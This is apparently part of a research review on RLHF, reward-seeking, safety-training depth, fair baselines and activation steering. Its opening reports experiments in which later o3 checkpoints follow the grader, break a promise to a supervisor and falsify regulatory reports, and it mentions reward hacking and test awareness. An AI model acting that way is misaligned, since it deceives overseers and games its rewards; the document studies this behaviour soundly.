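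The researchers fine-tuned the checkpoints on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. These described what the grader rewards and what some other party wants, but never showed a model acting on that information. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been unreliable, because a model may recognise the statement as a test.

They trained two copies of each checkpoint on opposite claims. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed this. The measure is

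gap = R(grader prefers double, users single) − R(grader prefers single, users double),

where R is the share of programs that mainly use double quotation marks. A positive gap means that the model's behaviour follows the grader. The conflict between the two parties is necessary because a model that knew only the grader's preference might reasonably guess that users share it.

On 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to anything they read in the documents.

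The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use an editing tool, but it needs that tool to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader was said to reward completion | Broke promise when grader was said to reward honesty |
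|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise, but multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. When both had learned that honesty pays, the late checkpoint was more honest, so a test under only that condition would have made it look safer. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

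Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to each please a known party, then checked whether their method could identify that party. It usually did, but the results were weaker for the version trained to please users. They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

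The o3 trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but didn't find the effect. This could mean that Olmo's training didn't produce reward-seeking, or that the documents didn't change its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

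### What follows for RLHF

The o3 and Anthropic experiments concern reinforcement learning in general and don't measure how much reward-seeking RLHF causes. The problem still applies to RLHF, because a policy that anticipates the reward model's score can look the same in training as one that does what raters want. The pressure towards reward-seeking may be weaker in a short RLHF run with a KL penalty than in a long run without one, but that is a guess.

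Reward-seeking can also depend on the setting. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF may be most sensitive to what is rewarded when it is in conversation, and a coding model trained with RLVR when it is writing code. Current assistants have usually had both kinds of training, so an assistant's good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence of how it will behave as an agent, using tools over many steps.

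Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, goes further in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (2026), arguing that the part of a model that converses and apologises doesn't seem to control the part that writes code. He bases the claim on his own use of two models and on one security incident, so it is closer to a hypothesis than a finding.

### Safety training that changes only the first words

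Behaviour can also fail to carry over within a single reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Qi and colleagues, compared the Gemma and Llama 2 models before and after their makers trained them to be safe assistants. The training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens in a reply.

The standard objective makes this outcome unsurprising. Suppose the reference model begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 10% of the time. Raising that to 99% adds about 2.2 nats of KL divergence. After an opening such as "I'm sorry", even a base model will probably continue with a refusal, so the rest of the reply needs little change. Once the policy nearly always refuses, it rarely produces harmful replies, so training has few chances to make their later tokens less likely. The policy can therefore get nearly all of the reward by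 changing a few words, even though the reward is accurate throughout. If a reply starts differently for any reason, little of the safety training affects what comes next.

Qi and colleagues proposed limiting how far the opening tokens' probabilities can move when a developer fine-tunes the model again. This makes the safety training harder to undo but leaves it shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tries to make it deeper by training in stages. The researchers measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe replies. Across three models, total suppression was about three times as large as with standard DPO. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

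The models also became harder to manipulate, so the deeper change had some practical value. But the 200 replies came from the same kind of data as the training set, so the suppression figures show that the training had an effect further into a reply, but not that it carried over to unfamiliar requests.

### Would broader training data solve the problem?

The obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of situations. If the coin had been in a different place each time, always running to the right would not have worked. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI provide the best evidence that training this way can make good behaviour carry over to new situations.

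The researchers wrote descriptions of 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model turn them into difficult conversations in 12 domains such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good reply. In one conversation, a manager wants to update the software of 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. A good reply proposes the least risky option and states the remaining risk.

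The researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations, then compared the resulting model with one trained on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of compute. They also varied the conversations and the reward.

| What replaced 5% of the training | Result compared with the standard mixture |
|---|---|
| Conversations in many domains, rewarded for the traits | Better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, by 9.1 percentage points on average over all 53 |
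| Health conversations only, rewarded for beneficial behaviour | Better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health |
| Conversations in many domains, rewarded for general helpfulness | No significant improvement on any of 10 evaluations |

The health-only model avoided reward hacking on impossible coding tasks 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the standard model. Conversely, a model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health evaluations.

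These results suggest that designing the reward carefully matters more than training on a wide range of conversations. Training in one domain was enough to improve behaviour in others, while training on varied conversations with a reward for general helpfulness had no significant effect. A developer who adds new prompts to RLHF but still asks raters which reply is more helpful might therefore gain little, though the experiment didn't use human comparisons.

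Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. In cases where neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals can't account for most of the gains.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, replicated the main findings on GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open-weight OpenAI model, but got much weaker results on two other models. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

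A more basic objection is that varied training tasks can't rule out reward-seeking, though they can rule out shortcuts such as always running to the right. A model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward will score well however many kinds of task the developer adds. Greater variety could even favour reward-seeking. Suppose a training run contains 10,000 attempts at one type of task. A shortcut that works only on that type can earn reward on every attempt. If the attempts are instead split equally among 100 types, each specialised shortcut can earn reward on only 100 of them, while working out what the grader wants can still earn it on all 10,000.

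*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model, in which enough extra variety in the training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rarer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. They argue that such measurements provide a shared basis for testing the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread.

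Training on varied tasks doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over doing what the user intends, because both strategies work across many kinds of task. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where the grader is wrong, because only that strategy earns the undeserved points. Broader data is therefore safer when the added tasks have accurate graders.

Ordinary evaluations can't show whether Jagadeesh and colleagues' models became more honest or better at predicting what graders want. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with 16 evaluations based on real user traffic. The new model did better on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points. A more direct test would be to give these models conflicting beliefs about the grader and the user, as Højmark and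 colleagues did with o3, and measure whose preferences they follow.

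## What an RLHF baseline is and what a fair comparison needs

Researchers who propose a new way to control language models often say how it compares with RLHF, which can mean four things. They may have trained a policy with PPO on the same data and reward model, used a DPO model to represent preference training in general, or applied their method to a released chat model that had already been through RLHF. Or they may cite RLHF in the introduction and never test it. To tell which, a reader has to look at the experiment's *arms*, meaning the methods the researchers ran.

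### Which arms recent papers ran

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) come close to a full RLHF baseline in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. Their method, PbCRL, learns safety limits from comparisons. They designed it mainly for robots and driving, but also ran what they call a preliminary test on a 1-billion-parameter language model. All four arms of the test used the same base model and human comparisons, which have separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge.

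| Arm | Win rate for helpfulness | Win rate for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.5% | 60.7% |
| RLSF, an earlier constraint method | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% |

Safe RLHF trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximises reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. PbCRL does the same but trains the cost model differently. On harmlessness, it leads PPO by 21.4 percentage points and Safe RLHF by 5.6. The smaller gap better measures what the change in cost model training adds, though either could be reported as an improvement over RLHF.

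Few comparisons include a full RLHF run, partly because it is expensive. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) call a complete training run the gold standard for testing a reward model, but they built a set of cheaper tests because such runs cost too much.

DPO is the usual substitute for an RLHF baseline. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) begins by discussing RLHF and cites the 2017 paper for it, but the only preference-trained model in its comparison is a released DPO version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The paper's own method, which chooses among 64 sampled replies without changing the model's weights, roughly matched the DPO model at summarising Reddit posts. PPO and online DPO have both beaten offline DPO in other experiments, so this result doesn't show that the method would match either of them.

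Work on *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activations as it runs, often starts from a released chat model. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 chat models. The comparison includes prompting, SFT and a steering method that learns from preferences, but not fine-tuning with RLHF or DPO. They measured side effects against the unsteered chat model, which had already been through RLHF, so the experiment can show what steering adds to RLHF but not whether steering could replace it. *RealControlBench* (2026) has a similar design, with eight baselines that range from the unmodified model and a prompted one to several kinds of steering.

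Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, call steering "a compelling alternative to RLHF and prompt engineering". They object that RLHF needs a lot of data and computing power and changes a model's weights in ways that are hard to interpret. They compare their steering method with two other steering methods on six models, but not with RLHF or prompting. Their results are therefore evidence about which of these steering methods works best, while their claim about RLHF is supported only by the argument in the introduction.

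### RLHF in citations and in practice

Many papers from 2026 still introduce RLHF as the leading method. *YaPO* (2026), a steering paper, calls it "the standard approach" and cites Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper and OpenAI's three later papers on language models. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) calls it "the dominant method", citing the 2017 paper and InstructGPT, then measures how adjectives in a prompt change the test scores of released models. That study didn't need an RLHF arm because it doesn't propose a replacement for RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calls RLHF-style reward-based fine-tuning "the canonical baseline" and does include a Safe RLHF arm.

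The two papers usually cited for RLHF support different claims. The 2017 paper is evidence for learning from human comparisons in general, but it contains no language model. The InstructGPT paper took a three-stage recipe that OpenAI had already used for summaries and applied it to general instructions. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) credits InstructGPT with popularising the pipeline and the 2017 paper with the underlying idea. Other papers are less precise. For example, Yang and colleagues cite InstructGPT for their SFT arm, though that arm covers only the first of InstructGPT's three stages.

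Neither citation is evidence of what developers do now. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) cites the same two papers but describes alignment as "historically" done by training a reward model and then using PPO. That is more accurate, since none of the 2026 recipes in Lambert and Timbers' survey follows the InstructGPT version.

*Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from September 2026, uses the name RLHF for a stage that trains on open-ended replies, which no automatic check can score. The stage takes its prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data but ignores the human choices recorded there. Instead, a publicly available reward model scores every reply, and a penalty lowers the scores of overlong ones. Any human judgement comes only from the data used to train the reward model. A new method that beat a 2022-style PPO policy might still lose to a policy trained this way.

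### What to measure

The most common measure is the win rate, usually with a draw counted as half a win. It means little unless the reader knows what the outputs were compared with. Hosseini and colleagues compared each reply with a reference answer from the dataset, and their starting model already won 62.9% of the time on Reddit summaries. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the term for how often a method's output beats the unaligned model's, so the starting model would score 50% by definition. A 70% win rate would therefore be a much bigger improvement over the starting model there than in Hosseini and colleagues' comparison.

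Win rates also depend on chance. For a win rate p over n independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 55 wins in 100, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45/100), or about 10 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be from 45% to 65%, so the method may be worse than its opponent. Raising the lower end to 50% would take about 380 comparisons at the same win rate. Hosseini and colleagues used 100 prompts per dataset. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) used 50 per task, which gives a margin of up to 14 points. Confirming PbCRL's 1.3-point lead over Safe RLHF in helpfulness would take more than 7,000 comparisons per arm if the two sets of comparisons were independent.

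Adding prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO five times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If each method is trained only once, a two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

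Comparing methods by reward is fairer at the same KL divergence from the starting model, because most methods can gain reward by changing the model more. Suppose a PPO run gains 2 points of reward at 16 nats and another method gains 1.5 points at 4 nats. If PPO's reward grew with the square root of the divergence, as Bai and colleagues observed for much of training, it had gained only about 1 point at 4 nats, so the other method gained more for the same amount of change. Researchers can estimate the divergence for steering and prompting too, by sampling replies and comparing the probabilities that the changed and unchanged models give them. A higher reward may still come from exploiting the reward model, so someone also has to judge the replies.

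A method can also damage abilities it wasn't meant to change. Yang and colleagues measured language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following before and after steering, along with social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. They ran each adjustable method at several strengths, since a single strength can make a method look either harmless or powerful. One of their summary scores is the harmonic mean of three ratings, each from 0 to 2, for showing the target concept, answering the question and writing fluently. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a 0 on any rating makes the whole score 0, so a method can't make up for gibberish by mentioning the concept often.

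RLHF itself did such damage mainly to the smaller models in Bai and colleagues' experiments. Many comparisons use models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, so they may exaggerate the damage RLHF does to larger ones.

Training uses compute once, while generation uses it for every reply. Suppose training takes as much compute as generating 10 million replies, and the alternative is to generate 64 replies and keep one. The alternative needs 63 extra generations per prompt, so training uses less compute overall after about 159,000 prompts. Scoring the 64 replies adds to the compute needed for selection. Hosseini and colleagues' method compares every pair, which takes 2,016 calls to a preference model per prompt. That preference model also had to be trained on comparisons, so the cost of collecting them belongs on both sides.

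### What can distort the result

Researchers know their own method best and usually spend the most effort tuning it. Experiments by Xu and colleagues suggested that poor tuning may explain some of the early results in which PPO did worse than DPO. *Pre-DPO* (2025) tunes its DPO baseline more carefully. It tries seven values of β, then four learning rates for each of the best two, for a total of 15 training runs before the comparison starts.

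Fair comparisons matter because many reported improvements are small. Li put 51 algorithms into one code base and tested 20 versions of DPO, including the original, with the same model, data and settings. None of the 19 modified versions was significantly better than the original. Li required a p-value below 0.0026, because 19 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 62% chance of producing at least one false positive. The best version scored 4.1 points higher than the original, with a p-value of 0.013. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also reports that several DPO variants failed to beat standard DPO.

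Rankings can also change with model size. In Li's tests of five methods, SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, came last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) was a far larger comparison, with 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs, but Li points out that it used only one model size and so could not have detected such a reversal. Li's results come from one family of models trained on mathematics problems and may not hold for conversation.

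Even a test with exact answers can measure formatting instead of mathematical ability. Li's 3-billion-parameter starting model got 62.9% on GSM8K when the scoring program accepted answers in any format, but 10.7% when it required a specific one. A method could gain 50 points under the strict scoring by teaching the model how to present its answers, without improving its mathematics.

A language model used as the judge may be biased towards one of the models being compared. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. The bias is hard to detect and is worse on subjective questions, which RLHF is supposed to help with. A reward model can cause the same problem. If the judge and the reward model were trained on similar comparisons, the judge may also overrate a policy that exploits the reward model's mistakes.

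An unrelated judge can still fail to separate the qualities it rates. Chittepu and colleagues used two specialised models, one scoring helpfulness and the other harm, and also had GPT-4o-mini rate both qualities. Across all the methods tested, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. GPT-4o-mini seems to have rated overall quality both times, so its scores barely changed when a method traded one quality for the other. Both kinds of judge still ranked Safe RLHF as the best overall compromise, which makes that result more convincing than a ranking from only one of them.

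Differences in reply length can skew comparisons, as they did in Stiennon and colleagues' summarising experiments. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports a *length-controlled* win rate beside the ordinary one. The length-controlled rate estimates how often a method would win if its replies were as long as its opponent's. If a lead mostly disappears after this correction, it came mainly from writing longer replies.

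Differences in the data each method uses are easy to miss. Hosseini and colleagues' DPO model was trained on two of their three datasets, and they note that comparing it with their method on those two would be unfair. The remaining dataset, of Reddit summaries, may put DPO at a disadvantage instead, because the DPO training data they list doesn't include it. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, the steering methods use one dataset to find a direction and another to set its strength, while the fine-tuning methods use only the second. Yang and colleagues evaluated most methods on up to 500 concepts but had the resources to evaluate SFT on only 20.

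### Checklist for a claim about RLHF

- Which arms did the researchers run, and did any of them learn from preference comparisons?
- Did all the arms start from the same model and have access to the same data?
- How many settings did the researchers try for each arm, and did they choose among them on the test prompts?
- Who was the opponent in the win rate, and who was the judge?
- Does the lead survive a correction for length and a judge unrelated to the reward model?
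- Is the lead larger than the margin of error and the variation between training runs?
- What happened to the model's other abilities at the strength that produced the lead?
- How much do training and each reply cost, including the reward model?

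## Steering a model's internal activations, compared with training

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, every layer passes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, to the next, and the last layer turns them into probabilities for the next token. RLHF changes the weights that produce the activations, while activation steering changes the activations directly as the model runs, without changing the weights.

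Researchers usually work out the change by comparing examples. To make a model more cheerful, they run it on cheerful texts and on neutral ones and record the activations at one layer. The difference between the two averages is the *steering vector*:

v = mean(cheerful activations) − mean(neutral activations).

When the model later writes a reply, they replace each activation h at that layer with

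h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. A negative α makes the model less cheerful.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose two cheerful texts produce the activations (4, 5) and (2, 5), which average (3, 5), and two neutral texts produce (1, 0) and (−1, 2), which average (0, 1). The steering vector is the difference between these averages, (3, 4). With α = 1, an activation of (1, 1) becomes (4, 5), the same as for the first cheerful text. With α = 10, it becomes (31, 41). The model may then produce nonsense, because its later layers were not trained on activations like that.

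### Origins and claimed advantages

The first researchers to steer language models computed a new vector for every query. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) contrasts this with later methods that use the same vector for every input. Three papers are usually cited for the later approach. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used it to make answers more truthful, taking the vector from a simple classifier trained on the activations. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) averaged the differences between many contrasting examples, a method that became a common baseline.

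The usual case against fine-tuning, as Heyman and Vandeputte describe it, is that it takes a lot of computing and typically a lot of human-labelled data. A steering vector can require far less of both. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings for 33,207 prompts, whereas Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used 200 examples for each vector. Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer can restore the original model by removing the vector, or choose a different strength for each user.

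Steering needs less data than RLHF partly because its task is narrower. A steering vector usually covers one trait that someone has already named and illustrated with examples, whereas InstructGPT's reward model had to learn from human rankings how to weigh many qualities against one another. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, so a customer who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use it.

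### Steering towards what people prefer

A few researchers have applied these ideas to preference comparisons and tested the result against preference training. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) first taught a model the difference between preferred and rejected replies. In one version, they fine-tuned two copies of the model, one on each kind of reply, and in the other they trained a single model to write either kind on instruction. They then ran the same text through both copies, or through the single model under both instructions, and took the difference between the activations at each position.

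The researchers did not add these differences while the final model was running. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, to reproduce the shifted activations by minimising

‖h_adapter − (h_base + αv)‖².

The experiment therefore compares ways of training a model, including one that uses activations as its target. Each version was trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons based on GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4 also judged the results by comparing each model's replies to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003.

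| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | 44.7% |
| SFT on the preferred replies | 73.5% |
| DPO | 83.7% |
| Activation differences from two models | 87.0% |
| Activation differences from one model | 87.4% |

PPO did far worse than imitating the preferred replies, whereas InstructGPT, which was also trained with PPO, clearly beat its own SFT model. This suggests that something was wrong with the PPO run or its reward model, so beating it is weak evidence for the method. DPO is a more useful comparison. The method's best version scored 3.8 points higher than DPO, just above the margin of error of about 3.4 points for the difference between two independent sets of judgements. Human evaluators preferred that version in 41% of comparisons and DPO in 21%, and called the rest ties. This is reasonable evidence that the method can compete with offline DPO on a small model.

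Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, steer the model as it writes. Like PPO, their method uses a value network V, which predicts the final reward from the current activations. At each token, it repeatedly adjusts an added vector u to raise that prediction:

u ← u + α∇V(h + u).

Here α is the size of each step, and the method takes 100 steps per token. This produces a different vector for each token. The value network learns from an existing reward model's scores, and an additional Bradley-Terry loss trains it to assign higher values to preferred replies than to rejected ones.

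The researchers tested two models on two preference datasets, with three language models as judges. They conclude that Pref-CTRL matches DPO, but DPO had the higher win rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, DPO won all four, by 2.2 to 6.6 points. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Pref-CTRL got higher reward scores than DPO with both models, yet DPO won five of the six comparisons. The steering may have exploited errors in the reward model, since Pref-CTRL's value network was trained on that model's scores.

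Pref-CTRL is still reversible, but it loses much of steering's advantage in data and computing. It still needs preference comparisons and a reward model, and it adds computation to every reply. The paper does not compare it with PPO.

### AxBench

Most research on steering concerns traits that someone can name, so prompting is an obvious alternative. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each one, a method has to make the model include the concept in its replies to unrelated instructions. The researchers used Google's Gemma 2 assistants with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and steered each at two layers.

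Each concept had 72 training replies that included it and 72 that did not. GPT-4o-mini wrote the first group for less than half a cent per concept. For the test, the researchers drew ten instructions per concept. They used five to choose the best of 14 steering strengths and reported the score on the other five.

A language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, responding to the instruction and writing fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Scores in the table are averages over the two layers for each model.

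| Method | 2B model | 9B model | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which trains edits to the activations | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| SFT of all the weights | 0.68 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

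Five other versions of steering averaged between 0.026 and 0.157. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few *features* chosen from a very large set. Another language model labels each feature with the concept it seems to represent, and researchers steer by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations.

The overall averages exaggerate the gap between prompting and SFT, mostly because they include prompting's scores on the larger model, where Wu and colleagues lacked the resources to run SFT. On the smaller model, where they ran SFT for only 20 concepts, prompting scored 0.71 and SFT 0.68.

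Prompting's lead over difference in means is much harder to dismiss. Difference in means was the best method at detecting whether a text contained a concept, so its vectors weren't poor representations of the concepts. Given one text with the concept and one without, it scored the one with the concept higher about 94% of the time. A simple classifier was equally good at detection but scored only 0.098 at steering. A direction can therefore be excellent for detecting a concept but poor for making the model write about it.

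AxBench doesn't test RLHF, and both of its Gemma models had already been tuned to follow instructions. Prompting scored high partly because of that tuning, since GPT-3 was much worse at following instructions before OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT. The benchmark is good evidence that someone who already has an assistant should try a prompt before a simple steering vector. It can't show whether steering could replace the training that produced the assistant, and a goal like mentioning a bridge in every reply is also very different from being helpful.

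### A partial rebuttal on sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders may have done poorly because their features were labelled wrongly. If a label is wrong, steering the feature adds something other than the concept the judge checks for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels they used often describe particular words rather than broader ideas.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead chose and labelled features using tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. If a feature was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", they labelled it "baseball". They discarded rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. Features from several forums steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. The result also held at a layer the researchers had not used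 to develop their method.

They call the result a partial rebuttal, and prompting still did better. LoRA is also a weak baseline on this model, scoring about 0.59 compared with 1.07 for prompting. The new test was probably easier, because it used selected features and simple topics instead of AxBench's 500 concepts. Prompting improved on the new topics too. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both sets kept their original labels, so part of the gain came from picking features that steer well.

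The evidence shows that AxBench underestimated what steering with a well-chosen feature can do, but Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and see its main value in research. If changing a feature changes the model's writing in the expected way, the feature's label is more likely to be right.

### Imitating what a prompt does

A prompt also changes a model's activations. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this by taking a reply the model had written with an instruction such as "be sycophantic" and running it through the model again without the instruction. The difference in activations at each token is the prompt's effect. This effect was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas ordinary steering is equally strong at every token.

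They therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

h′ = h + α λ(h) v, with λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b).

Training finds v, w and b by making the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. For example, if w = (1, 0) and b = −2, an activation of (1, 1) gives λ = 0, so the method leaves it unchanged. An activation of (4, 1) gives λ = 2, so the method adds 2αv to it.

Applied at every layer, this method beat prompting on the two parts of AxBench that Heyman and Vandeputte tested. It scored 0.871 against 0.731 on the smaller model and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger one. On the smaller model, its responses included the concept more often than prompted ones but followed the instructions noticeably less well. In three other models, the method also produced three personality traits more strongly than prompting did at the same level of coherence.

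Steering was less reliable for formatting instructions, such as a required number of sections. On the larger Gemma model, prompting succeeded 85.7% of the time and the best steering method 71.9%. Combining the two raised success to as much as 93.1%, which suggests that steering may be more useful as an addition to prompts than as a replacement.

How researchers find the vector seems to matter more than the fact that it is fixed. At one layer of the larger Gemma model, the difference-in-means vector scored 0.322, while a fixed vector trained to imitate the prompt scored 0.903. On the smaller model, the score rose only from 0.178 to 0.311. But finding these better vectors requires training and a prompt that already works, so it is no longer a simple subtraction.

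### Which behaviours respond

Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B and found large differences between types of behaviour. The table gives average scores out of 100 for how strongly the replies showed the intended behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
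| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but does not supply knowledge well. A convincing imitation of Marie Curie requires facts about her life and work, and adding the same vector at every token is a crude way to elicit them. Among formatting habits, the fifth type, steering worked well for double spacing but often made the use of capital letters worse.

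As steering strength increased, the intended behaviour usually increased at first and then declined, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. Over all trials, steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and about 88 for prompted replies. These averages include strengths from 1 to 20, so a carefully chosen strength might do less damage. The researchers found no easy way to predict which vectors would work. The distance between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with success.

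### Side effects on other behaviours

A steering vector can also change behaviours unintentionally. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured this for 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They generated about 128,000 replies per model at various steering strengths and had another model rate each reply on all 67.

Between 47 and 52 of the steering vectors reliably changed their intended behaviour. On average, each also affected about 22 to 33 other behaviours. A typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, and the strongest exceeded one point on the smallest model. Random vectors, used as a control, changed the ratings by only about 0.007.

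Much of the pattern came from a single trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, but some effects were harder to predict. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A common safety check, measuring whether two steering vectors point in similar directions, can't predict this asymmetry because the similarity is the same whichever vector comes first. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

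Ong and colleagues made better predictions by estimating how a steering vector's effect would travel through the later layers. Without steering the model, they correctly predicted whether a flagged side effect would be an increase or a decrease 68% to 78% of the time. These predictions are useful for deciding what to test but too unreliable to replace testing.

They did not measure the same 67 behaviours before and after RLHF, so their results don't show which method has more side effects. RLHF does have an advantage here, because training tends to discourage changes that make replies worse in ways raters would notice, while adding a fixed vector involves no such check.

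### Steering during training

A common problem in reinforcement learning is that a policy can't learn from behaviour it never tries. Steering can also help with this. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to make rare behaviour more common during training. For each prompt, it generates a group of replies at different steering strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3, then rewards correct answers and adds a bonus in proportion to the strength.

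If all five replies are correct and the bonus equals the steering strength, the rewards are 0.7, 0.85, 1, 1.15 and 1.3. Ordinary GRPO would provide no training signal from five equally correct replies, but here the advantages range from −1.41 to 1.41, so training moves the policy towards the steered behaviour. If the most strongly steered reply were wrong, its reward would be 0.3, the lowest in the group, and training would make it less likely. After training, the model produces the behaviour without steering.

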